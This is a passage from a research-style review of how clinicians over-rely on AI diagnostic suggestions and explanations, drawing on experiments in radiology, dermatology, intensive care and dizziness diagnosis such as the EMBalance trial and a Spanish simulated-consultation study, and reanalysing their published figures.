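The poor result for the list is a reason to be cautious about adding alternatives to a system's output, as the clinicians in the balance study requested. One patient, a 59-year-old woman with masses in her liver and in an eye that had been blind for years, had a melanoma of the eye. The list put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by four other diagnoses, none of them melanoma. The comments gave reasons for the first diagnosis and against each of the others. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list seem complete, which discourages radiologists from thinking of a sixth.

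However, the rates at which radiologists followed the list are not strictly comparable with the other rates, because the list was wrong about more patients and some of its mistakes may have been more plausible.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict disappears when the comparisons are set side by side. Written reasons alone did not clearly make people reject more wrong advice than a short answer or a bare prediction did in any of these experiments. They led laypeople, medical students and non-specialist doctors to accept more of it. They made little difference among the radiologists, and the measure used with the primary care physicians was not sensitive enough to detect a change.

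The evidence is weaker on why the harm appeared in some groups and not in others. Jabbour, Khanna, Xu, Spitzer and their colleagues randomly assigned the kind of explanation, and Kayser and colleagues gave everyone all four conditions in random order. Those comparisons can show how an explanation affects one group on one task, although in Spitzer's study the advice changed along with the explanation. Any comparison between students in Wuhan and radiologists in the United States is an inference, because the cases, language models and scoring methods also differed.

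Expertise is the most popular explanation. Researchers can't assign it at random, but Xu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. After adjustment, the proportion who were deferential was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037), although this result relies on the same flawed measure.

Other results suggest that expertise offers limited protection against wrong advice. In the experiment with boxes and similar X-rays, 60% of the participants were radiologists, and overall accuracy with wrong advice was about 25%. Even if every other physician had been wrong every time, the radiologists could have been right in only about 41% of the cases with wrong advice. According to RSNA, specialists rated wrong advice as much less useful than correct advice, while non-specialists saw a smaller difference.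 So the specialists had some sense of which advice was poor, but many of them still followed it.

People who know more also start with more correct answers that wrong advice can change. In the study by Khanna and colleagues, wrong advice with an explanation did the most harm to students who had answered well but without much confidence. They lost 12.4 points, while the other groups lost between three and six.

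It probably also matters whether people can check an explanation against the patient or the image. The best evidence is from Kayser and colleagues, because the same participants followed wrong advice less often when a heatmap accompanied the text. If the text attributes a shadow to pneumonia, the reader can use the heatmap to check whether the system based its output on that shadow. Interviews in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of software that assesses how far a cancer has spread, also support this. One kind of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions and catch mistakes about them, but not mistakes in how the software had combined the lesions into a stage. Interviewees most trusted the explanation that came closest to clinical reasoning.

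But clinicians could inspect the biased models' heatmaps just as easily, and those heatmaps didn't help. The difference may come from the question the clinicians had to answer. Kayser's participants had to decide whether one named finding was present, so a heatmap in the wrong place was directly relevant. Jabbour's participants had to weigh symptoms, laboratory results and an X-ray for three possible diseases, and the heatmap concerned only the X-ray. No experiment has directly varied the type of question.

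Reasons may help only when a clinician can refute them. A general practitioner has nothing specific to contradict in "The pattern of symptoms is typical of BPPV," whereas a patient can deny that "the spells last less than a minute." Step-by-step reasoning tends to contain more specific claims, and a radiologist who knows that one of them is false can discard the conclusion. This would explain why longer reasoning didn't make wrong advice more persuasive to radiologists, and why laypeople, who couldn't judge whether an irregular border meant cancer, were easily misled.

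How the reasons were produced may also matter. In the skin experiments, GPT-4V justified a verdict that another model had already reached, so it made the strongest case it could even when the verdict was wrong. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 set out its reasoning before reaching a diagnosis, so readers had at least a chance to notice a flawed step. Both ideas fit the results, but they are inferences from comparing separate studies.

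To test the effect of explanations, researchers would have to change the reasons given and keep everything else the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to do this. In ten cases, clinicians chose an insulin dose without help, then with the AI's recommended dose, then with the same recommendation and a faulty explanation. The researchers made the explanations faulty by shuffling the patient's features and their supposed weights, and did not tell the clinicians. If people accept a dose as readily with scrambled reasons as with sound ones, the mere presence of an explanation is persuading them.

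Xu and colleagues randomised the timing of the advice, showing half of their participants the AI's output before they answered and half afterwards. Among physicians with written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first, but with 153 physicians spread over eight groups, that is a difference of about four people. Among laypeople, the average increase of 8.4 points was not statistically significant. The order did not affect final accuracy in either experiment.

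Timing alone can't explain the conflict. Khanna's students answered before they saw any advice, and the reasons still led them away from the right drug. Spitzer's radiologists answered only once, with the advice already available, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed fewer than a third of the wrong diagnoses.

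## What clinicians say about explanations compared with what they do

Radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues found the three kinds of GPT-4 output about equally helpful, but those who saw the list of five diagnoses followed wrong advice more than twice as often as those who saw step-by-step reasoning. A survey of their opinions would not have revealed this difference. Participants in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues preferred written explanations to heatmaps, although the written explanations misled them more often.

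People can also misjudge what influences them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a test of a prototype that advises on nurses' rosters. Four participants said explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but adding explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions participants accepted.

A rating records how convincing or useful something seems, while acceptance also depends on what else the clinician could do. Suppose two general practitioners rate their trust in a suggested diagnosis of benign paroxysmal positional vertigo at four out of seven. One rejects it because she suspects vestibular migraine, while the other accepts it because he has no better idea. In signal detection theory terms, the doctors find the suggestion equally plausible but have different thresholds for accepting it, and the rating doesn't measure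 the threshold.

### Trust and acceptance in a study of mostly nurses

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports trust and acceptance for the same cases. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each read 21 vignettes of common adult illnesses, 10 with a correct recommendation and 11 with a deliberately wrong one. On one screen, they accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of these three ratings. Participants learned whether each recommendation was correct only after they had answered.

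After statistical adjustment, trust scores were 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones. Participants accepted 84% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. (These figures count 50 missing answers as rejections. Without them, the rates are 87% and 52%.)

Trust and acceptance therefore moved in the same direction, but the trust scores alone would have been misleading. A developer who had collected only those scores could have reported that clinicians trust wrong advice significantly less, which sounds like a safeguard, without finding out that they still accepted half of it.

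The averages can't show whether participants doubted the wrong recommendations and accepted them anyway. The first wrong recommendation came fifth, after four correct ones. In one of the two series of vignettes, the mean trust score fell from 5.4 to 3.6 at that point, and 16 of 34 participants accepted the recommendation. All 34 may have given middling scores, with about half accepting the recommendation regardless. Or those who accepted it may have given scores near 6 and those who rejected it scores near 1, in which case everyone acted in line with their trust. The paper acknowledges that it did not establish whether individuals recognised errors before accepting them.

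A low trust score may not reflect doubt about the advice itself. Trust scores were about half a point lower on vignettes that participants found harder to diagnose. A nurse who finds a case hard may give a low score because she is unsure about the whole case, including her own ability to judge the recommendation. She also has less basis for choosing an alternative.

The 50% figure may not carry over to doctors in practice. Nurses don't ordinarily make diagnoses of this kind alone, and the researchers recruited participants through a paid online panel without checking their professional credentials. The system was also wrong more often than right, and participants learned this as they went along, so they may have been unusually cautious.

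### The explanations that physicians rated highest

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 participants, most of them physicians and 15% medical students, about explanations for chest X-ray diagnoses. Of the 33 participants, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis. All participants then rated eight kinds of explanation, and a diagnosis with no explanation, from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for three of these nine options.

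| | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray with a written report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |

Participants also saw one correct and one false AI diagnosis with each kind of explanation. Across all kinds, half of them trusted the false diagnoses. Even with the top-rated combination of box and report, 32% of the participants' own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. The paper doesn't make clear whether these percentages include the cases with correct AI advice. If they do, the error rate for false advice alone could be nearly twice as high.

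The ratings did have some value as a warning, since clinicians rated heatmaps poorly and also made the most false diagnoses with them. But each kind of explanation came with only one false AI diagnosis, so the heatmap may have been paired with a difficult X-ray. The study also didn't measure how clinicians performed without AI, so some of their mistakes may have had nothing to do with it.

A good rating doesn't guarantee that an explanation supports the AI's diagnosis. In one of the paper's illustrations, the AI diagnoses atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. The report meant to explain this describes a small pneumothorax, which is air trapped outside the lung, and doesn't mention atelectasis. A physician could honestly rate that report as easy to understand without noticing that it supports a different diagnosis.

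### How a good explanation can mislead

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Painting the Black Box White*, asked clinicians whether explanations were correct. Forty-four cardiology residents and specialists interpreted 20 electrocardiograms with a simulated AI system that was right 70% of the time. A cardiologist wrote the explanations, and 40% of them were wrong or not fully relevant. Participants gave one diagnosis after seeing the AI's advice and another after reading the explanation. They also rated how comprehensible, appropriate and useful each explanation was, having been told that "appropriate" meant related to the advice, plausible and correct.

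The ratings barely differed between correct and wrong explanations, but participants who rated the explanations more highly changed their diagnosis more often after reading them (a correlation of 0.57). The correlation was 0.52 for changes from a wrong diagnosis to a right one and 0.39 for changes from right to wrong, though the 0.39 was not statistically significant.

These results suggest that the ratings measured persuasiveness more than quality. Thinking well of an explanation may lead someone to change a diagnosis, but having just changed a diagnosis may also give them a reason to think well of the explanation that prompted it. Residents also gave higher ratings than specialists, so part of the correlation may arise because less experienced readers tend to rate explanations more generously and are easier to persuade.

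Cabitza and colleagues warn of a "white-box paradox", in which a clear, reassuring and persuasive explanation misleads the people it was meant to help. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) distinguishes this from the more familiar failure in which a poor explanation makes users reject correct advice.

A patient with vestibular migraine may have spells that last a few minutes and sometimes start when she rolls over in bed. The software might wrongly suggest BPPV and explain that her spells are brief and that rolling over brings them on. Both statements are true, relevant and easy to check against what she has told the doctor, so the explanation would probably get high ratings. But these qualities also make the wrong diagnosis more convincing, and rewriting the explanation to raise its ratings further could strengthen that effect.

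The experiment is only weak evidence that this happens often, because the correlation with harmful changes could be due to chance and participants changed their diagnoses more when the AI's advice was right. The more useful finding is that trained readers, when asked whether an explanation was correct, rated wrong explanations almost the same as correct ones.

### Reported usefulness in intensive care

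Doctors' reports of how useful they found an explanation may also be a poor guide to how they used it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. An AI-suggested dose shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour. When the suggestion came with a list of the factors that had influenced it, the average shift was 85 ml an hour. The doctors' ratings of the explanations were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained doses, and the researchers concluded that such ratings are a questionable way to evaluate explanations.

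That conclusion is reasonable, but this comparison can't fully support it. An explanation can also be useful because it shows a doctor that the suggested dose is a bad idea, and that doctor would rate the explanation highly but reject the dose. There was no agreed right dose for these patients, so the study couldn't separate sensible rejections from mistaken ones.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which some of the AI's suggested doses were deliberately unsafe. Nineteen intensive care physicians treated a mannequin while wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. They looked at the AI's screen more when the dose was unsafe, but nearly all the extra attention went to the dose rather than the four explanations beside it. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 overall,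 but their ratings of each one were unrelated to how often they looked at it. Looking is an imperfect measure of use, because a physician may understand a simple chart at a glance and have to stare at a confusing one. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest increase in attention to the explanations.

### What ratings can predict

The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that in ten of 11 studies, clinicians' prior attitudes towards AI predicted how readily they accepted its advice. But clinicians who trust AI more may accept more of its wrong advice as well as more of its correct advice, as the dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues did.

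Ratings of individual recommendations can also reflect how well a group tells good advice from bad. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, when advice was labeled as coming from AI, radiologists rated wrong advice about 1.0 point lower than correct advice, while internal and emergency physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. If every right answer after correct advice came from accepting it, the published accuracy figures imply a d′ of about 1.3 for the radiologists and 0.4 for the others. So the radiologists distinguished good advice from bad more clearly in both their ratings and their decisions. But they still accepted about half of the wrong advice, a rate that can't be worked out from a one-point difference in ratings.

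Researchers seldom collect enough information to compare what clinicians say about explanations with what they do. Of the 45 studies in the review, only five measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together.

### What interviews can find out

In a study by Liedeker and colleagues, epilepsy physicians read about ten real patients, each of whom had had an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has psychological causes. The physicians wrote their own diagnosis and reasons for each patient before rating the computer-generated explanations.

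The physicians found the explanations at least moderately comprehensible, but rated their completeness as low to moderate. Most would not have used anything similar to explain a case to a colleague. In their own reasons, they often described a patient as a typical example of a condition, along with a list of symptoms or a remark that nothing suggested another cause. None of the computer's templates could express typicality, which may be part of why the explanations seemed incomplete. In the interviews, some physicians asked for additions such as graphics and statistics, while others worried about having too much to read. They also suggested giving less experienced doctors more detail.

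The researchers could not have learned any of this from a follow rate. If physicians had rejected a correct diagnosis, the researchers would have known that the explanation failed, but not that it lacked any indication of how reliable the system was.

However, designing explanations to suit clinicians' sense of relevance can hide a model's mistakes. The software first identified the findings that had most influenced the model. If medical experts had not listed a finding as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less influential one that was on the list. This probably made the explanations more plausible, but it also made them less faithful to the model. If a model diagnosed epilepsy for an irrelevant reason, the replacement would hide the best evidence of its mistake. The physicians' ratings could not have exposed this problem, and the researchers did not include deliberately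 wrong diagnoses, which might have exposed it.

For dizziness software, researchers could interview general practitioners to learn what they think "BPPV, 87%" means, which findings they expect to see and whether they would have time to read them. To find out whether the explanation helps them reject a wrong diagnosis of BPPV in a patient with migraine, researchers would need to show them that diagnosis with and without the explanation.

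Asking the same doctors to rate each suggestion would then help explain the result, if researchers compared each rating with that doctor's decision. Doctors who accept BPPV and rate it highly have not noticed the error, so they need better evidence against the diagnosis. Those who accept it despite rating it low already have doubts, and might do better with a button for "unsure, refer to a specialist".

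## Trials and simulated consultations in which the system makes its own errors

The EMBalance prototype study used fictional patients and wrong diagnoses chosen by the researchers. Bamiou and colleagues later tested the finished system on real patients with dizziness in Britain, Germany, Greece and Belgium. They planted no errors, but the system made many of its own, and the trial's published tables allow a rough estimate of how often doctors could have followed them.

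### The EMBalance trial

The researchers randomly assigned 200 patients to see a primary care doctor who either used the system or worked without it. Five patients missed a later specialist appointment and one withdrew, which left 100 patients in the group with the system and 94 in the group without. In Britain, the patients came from seven general practices. In each of the other three countries, the primary care site was the university hospital where the specialists worked, so the primary care doctors there may have differed from ordinary general practitioners.

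The system was trained on the records of 984 patients, with a separate model for each disorder. It guided the doctor through the history and then the bedside tests, with instructions for each test. It then listed possible diagnoses and rated each as high, medium or low probability. The researchers told the doctors to expect more than one suggestion and asked them to use their own judgement in choosing from the list or discarding it. A specialist was then to see each patient within seven days, do a full set of hearing and balance tests and judge whether the doctor's diagnosis was correct. The specialists did not know which patients' doctors had used the system. The specialist appointments also limited the harm that wrong advice could do.

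The doctors' diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in 54 of 100 cases with the system and 39 of 94 (41.5%) without it. The paper gives an odds ratio of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 2.42), but these counts give about 1.66 (0.94 to 2.92). The published figure may come from the paper's counts of individual diagnoses, 52 of 107 with the system and 37 of 89 without it, which give 1.33. Both intervals include 1, so the trial can't rule out that the system made no difference.

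If the improvement is real, the suggestions may not have caused it. A doctor who lays the patient back and watches her eyes in order to enter the result learns something useful before any diagnosis appears. The system's top-ranked diagnoses were right for 42 of the 100 patients, almost exactly as often as the doctors without the system. Doctors who accepted only those suggestions would therefore have been no more accurate.

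### Correct suggestions that doctors passed over

The system included the right diagnosis among its high-ranked suggestions for 42 patients and among its medium-ranked ones for another 21, or 63 in all. The doctors diagnosed 54 patients correctly, so for at least nine patients the doctor had the right diagnosis on the screen and chose a different one.

The doctors passed over at least nine correct suggestions. The count is nine if they were wrong about all 37 patients for whom the system had no correct suggestion in its top two ranks, and it rises by one for each of those patients they got right. If they got ten right, they passed over 19 of the 63 correct suggestions, an under-reliance rate of 30%.

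The system was particularly weak at identifying vestibular migraine, suggesting it for 12 of the 27 patients who had it. Doctors using the system diagnosed it in 8 of the 27 (30%), compared with 6 of 17 (35%) for doctors without the system. Bamiou and colleagues suggest that doctors may have distrusted the technology or found its specialist vocabulary unfamiliar.

### How many wrong suggestions doctors can have followed

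The paper has one table of the system's suggestions and another of the doctors' final diagnoses, but it doesn't link them patient by patient. Together, the tables give an upper limit on over-reliance. The limits below are calculated from the published counts and do not appear in the paper.

For example, the system gave lesions of the brainstem or cerebellum, which include strokes, a high or medium rank in 41 patients. The specialists confirmed this diagnosis in six, so about 35 of the suggestions were false. The doctors diagnosed such a lesion in 14 patients, nine of them wrongly. They followed at most nine of the false suggestions, because each one they followed would have become a wrong final diagnosis.

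| Diagnosis | False suggestions | Wrong final diagnoses with the system | Highest possible follow rate | Wrong final diagnoses without the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstem or cerebellar lesion | about 35 | 9 of 93 | 26% | 3 of 84 |
| Ménière's disease | 23 | 3 of 95 | 13% | 8 of 88 |
| BPPV | about 22 | 8 of 74 | 36% | 7 of 70 |

(Two of the counts are approximate because the paper's columns differ by one patient. The second and fourth columns of counts are out of the patients who did not have the disorder.)

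The true follow rates could be much lower. Some of the nine wrong diagnoses of a brainstem or cerebellar lesion may be in patients for whom the system ranked that diagnosis low or didn't suggest it at all. Doctors may also have reached some of the others on their own. In the group without the system, doctors wrongly diagnosed BPPV in 10% of the patients who didn't have it, compared with 11% in the group with the system, so the system's false suggestions of BPPV had little visible effect on the overall rate.

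Wrong diagnoses of brainstem or cerebellar lesions were more common with the system, and wrong diagnoses of Ménière's disease were less common, but either difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.14 and 0.12). A false alarm about a brain lesion is also the safer kind of mistake, but when about 35 of 41 alarms are false, doctors may learn to ignore them.

The result is clearest for Ménière's disease, though only five patients in the group with the system had it. The system suggested the disease for all five, and the doctors diagnosed it in all five. They accepted at most three of the system's 23 wrong suggestions of the disease, perhaps because a doctor can check the suggestion by asking about hearing loss and ringing in the ears.

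Across all seven diagnostic categories, the doctors could have followed at most 34 of 116 false suggestions (29%). There are two conflicting counts for persistent postural-perceptual dizziness (PPPD), a chronic unsteadiness without a current structural cause in the ear, and using the higher one raises the limit to 43 (37%).

### Why a ranked list is easier to reject

In the study by Bussone and colleagues, clinicians accepted 67% of planted errors, about twice the upper limit in the trial. The format of the advice could explain the whole difference, so these results don't show that doctors take more care with real patients.

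The prototype showed a single diagnosis, so a clinician who rejected it had no other suggestion on the screen. The finished system showed a list, and choosing one diagnosis from a list usually means leaving the others. The system made 183 high- or medium-ranked suggestions for its 100 patients, while the doctors recorded 89 diagnoses in the same categories, so they had to leave at least 94 suggestions unused, whatever they thought of them. If a list contains BPPV and vestibular migraine and only one is correct, a doctor who picks one at random will reject the incorrect one half the time.

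Most of the suggestions had to be wrong for the same reason. Only 67 of the 183 were right, or 37%. (The paper prints this share as 80.7%, which its own counts contradict.)

A list without the right diagnosis is a harder test, because the doctor has to reject every suggestion. The radiologists who saw lists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues did badly at this. In the EMBalance trial, the equivalent cases would be the 37 patients for whom no high- or medium-ranked suggestion was right. The doctors' decisions for those patients would be the best available measure of over-reliance, but Bamiou and colleagues don't report them.

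### Fewer referrals to specialists

Doctors with the system chose the right treatment plan in 48% of cases, compared with 31% for doctors without it (odds ratio 2.07, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 3.72). Doctors with the system referred two of their 100 patients to a specialist, while those without it referred 12 of 94. Bamiou and colleagues consider the lower referral rate an improvement that would save money.

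It may be one, but 46 of the patients in the group with the system had a wrong final diagnosis, and their doctors referred at most two of them. Outside a trial, at least 44 patients would have left with the wrong diagnosis and no specialist appointment. Without the system, the minimum was 43 of 94, so the trial doesn't show that the system made this worse. It does suggest a form of over-reliance that a follow rate would miss. General practitioners who have no idea what is wrong with a dizzy patient will often refer her, but they may not if the system shows them a plausible list.

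### How often newer systems are wrong

Callejas Pastor, Ryu and colleagues published a machine learning model for vestibular diagnosis in 2025. According to the American Academy of Audiology, they used data from 3,349 patients who had first attended Seoul National University Hospital, and patients have to answer 145 questions about their history. On The Level's *A New Tool to Help Diagnose Vestibular Disorders* (2025) gives the model's accuracy as 88.4%, but this includes the 27.5% of cases in which it named a similar disorder instead of the correct one. It was exactly right in 60.9% and wrong in 11.6%. A researcher measuring over-reliance on this model would have to decide whether to count those similar diagnoses as errors, which would raise the error rate from 12% to 39%. The decision should depend on whether the suggested disorder and the correct one need different treatment.

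The model covers six disorders, but stroke isn't one of them, so anything it suggested for a patient with a stroke would be wrong. Its developers also tuned it to catch as many cases of BPPV and vestibular migraine as possible, which tends to produce more false suggestions of both. The neurologist Amir Kheradmand notes in On The Level that specialists' opinions served as the standard, so the figures measure how well the model imitates an expert.

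The language model agent that Lu and colleagues tested in Chinese vertigo clinics was wrong about 36 of 176 patients, or 20%. That is much lower than EMBalance's 37%, but the two figures come from different patients and were counted differently. Lu and colleagues also gave 227 written histories to ten language models and five specialists. The best models were right in 69.6% of cases and the specialists' majority vote in 63.9%. If specialists go wrong that often when they have only the history, many errors of a system that also works from the history alone will be impossible to spot without examining the patient.

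These figures make the planted-error studies look less artificial. The finished system's high-ranked suggestions omitted the right diagnosis for 58 of 100 patients, so the prototype that was wrong for half its patients looks less unusual.

### The German trial

A larger trial was due to follow. In *Computerized clinical decision system and mobile application with expert support*, Filippopulos, Huppert and colleagues (2020) described a project called PoiSe, in which Bavarian practices would use a diagnostic platform, an app for patients, and training and advice from specialists. They planned to randomise 60 practices with 600 patients. Randomising whole practices avoids a weakness of the EMBalance trial, which randomised patients. A doctor who saw patients in both groups could have learned questions from the system and asked them of patients in the comparison group.

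The design made reliance hard to measure. Practices would receive the whole package or none of it, so a benefit might come from the training rather than the software. Specialists would check the diagnoses only after three months, by which time many patients with BPPV or vestibular neuritis would probably have recovered. The main patient outcome was how much dizziness limited daily life, measured by questionnaire.

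LMU Munich's *GBA new healthcare approaches* lists funding of about €4.5 million from 2020 to 2023. The trial's results do not seem to have been published. A copy of the registry entry, MedPath's *Prevention, online feedback and interdisciplinary therapy of vertigo via e-Health*, gives a reduced target of 210 patients, still lists the trial as recruiting and contains no results. Under the original plan's assumptions, the smallest difference that a trial of 210 patients could reliably detect is about nine points on the 100-point questionnaire, compared with six points for the full trial.

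The 2026 review *Improving the Diagnostic Workup of Vertigo* reports that the algorithm the project produced was right in 71% of cases at the Munich hospital and detected 93.8% of strokes and similar events, so it missed about one in 16. The review describes the algorithm's use in primary care as a future plan.

### Simulated consultations with a hidden baseline

None of these studies measured what doctors would have decided without the system for the patients it got wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), a study of general diagnosis, did something close to this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model, using 40 deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to the conversation and kept updating its suggested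 diagnoses. The assistant was made by Medsys AI, which is also among the authors' affiliations.

For each consultation, the researchers randomly chose whether the doctor could see the assistant's suggestions. The assistant still generated suggestions when they were hidden, so the researchers could measure how often doctors made the assistant's mistakes without having seen them. This rate is the unaided baseline, b, for errors that a real system made.

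| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| When the assistant was wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| When the assistant was right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

(The lower row assumes that the assistant was right in every consultation that the study didn't class as wrong.)

A study that hid no suggestions would have reported an over-reliance rate of 57%, although most of that agreement would have occurred anyway. After statistical adjustment, seeing the wrong suggestion raised agreement with it by 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8). Because the interval includes zero, Cusacovich and colleagues call this a possible sign of over-reliance.

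The counts for correct suggestions make that reading more plausible. Seeing the suggestions raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when the assistant was right and 16 when it was wrong. The follow rates imply a discrimination score (d′) of 0.74 when suggestions were visible and 0.61 when they were hidden. Like many of the explanations in earlier experiments, visible suggestions mainly increased agreement in general.

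The published totals also suggest that wrong suggestions displaced right answers. Doctors who saw the suggestions gave the right first diagnosis in 79 consultations, and 73 of their answers matched a correct suggestion. If all 73 were right answers, only six right answers came from the 51 consultations in which the assistant was wrong (12%). The same calculation for consultations with hidden suggestions gives 14 of 47 (30%). The difference has a p-value of about 0.04 (Fisher's exact test), but the test does not account for repeated doctors and cases, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

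The assistant still improved accuracy overall. Doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment the right one was on their list in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% without. The assistant helped most in hard cases, and it lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the easiest quarter. But the researchers defined easy cases as those that the unaided doctors had mostly got right. Some of those doctors will have been lucky, so this definition inflates unaided accuracy in the easy cases and leaves little room for doctors with the assistant to do better.

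Doctors in the study weren't asked for a diagnosis before the suggestions appeared. The data can therefore be used to estimate average deference, but they can't show which doctors gave up a right answer.

### What only a system's own errors can show

The 40% baseline is high because the doctor and the assistant worked from the same conversation. If the doctor never asked about a rash, neither could take it into account. Like CORA, the assistant tended to make errors on cases that doctors also find difficult.

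A doctor's mistake can cause the system to make one. Suppose a general practitioner does the Dix-Hallpike test on a woman with vestibular migraine, takes any eye movement as a positive result and enters it. The software then suggests BPPV, which looks like independent confirmation but is based on the doctor's misreading. A vignette that supplies the correct findings can't produce this error. Bamiou and colleagues acknowledge that inexperienced doctors may have given their system poor information, and they plan for the next version to query entries that don't fit together, such as a positive Dix-Hallpike test in a patient whose vertigo lasts for hours. Such a query could help more than an explanation, because it would prompt the doctor to recheck the patient.

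Researchers can't assign real errors at random, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case. Running the system silently for a comparison group largely solves this, as in the Spanish study.

To measure reliance, a trial also has to log the doctor's diagnosis of each patient before seeing any suggestions, every suggestion with its rank and the time it appeared, and the final diagnosis. Asking for a first diagnosis may make doctors less willing to change their minds, but a trial could measure that effect by asking only a random half of them.

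The EMBalance researchers already have the suggestions and the final diagnoses for their 100 patients. A table linking the two would replace the upper limits above with actual follow rates, even without the first answers. The clinics studied by Lu and colleagues have most of what is needed for a new trial, because the agent already made its diagnoses there without the clinicians seeing them. Researchers could test reliance by showing the output to a random half of the clinicians.

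A trial that relies on the system's own errors would have to be large. To reliably detect a rise from 39% to 56% in matching wrong diagnoses, roughly the adjusted difference in the Spanish study, researchers would need about 130 wrong suggestions in each group. If the agent were wrong for 20% of patients, each group would need about 640 patients to produce that many, and more once the analysis accounted for each doctor seeing many patients.
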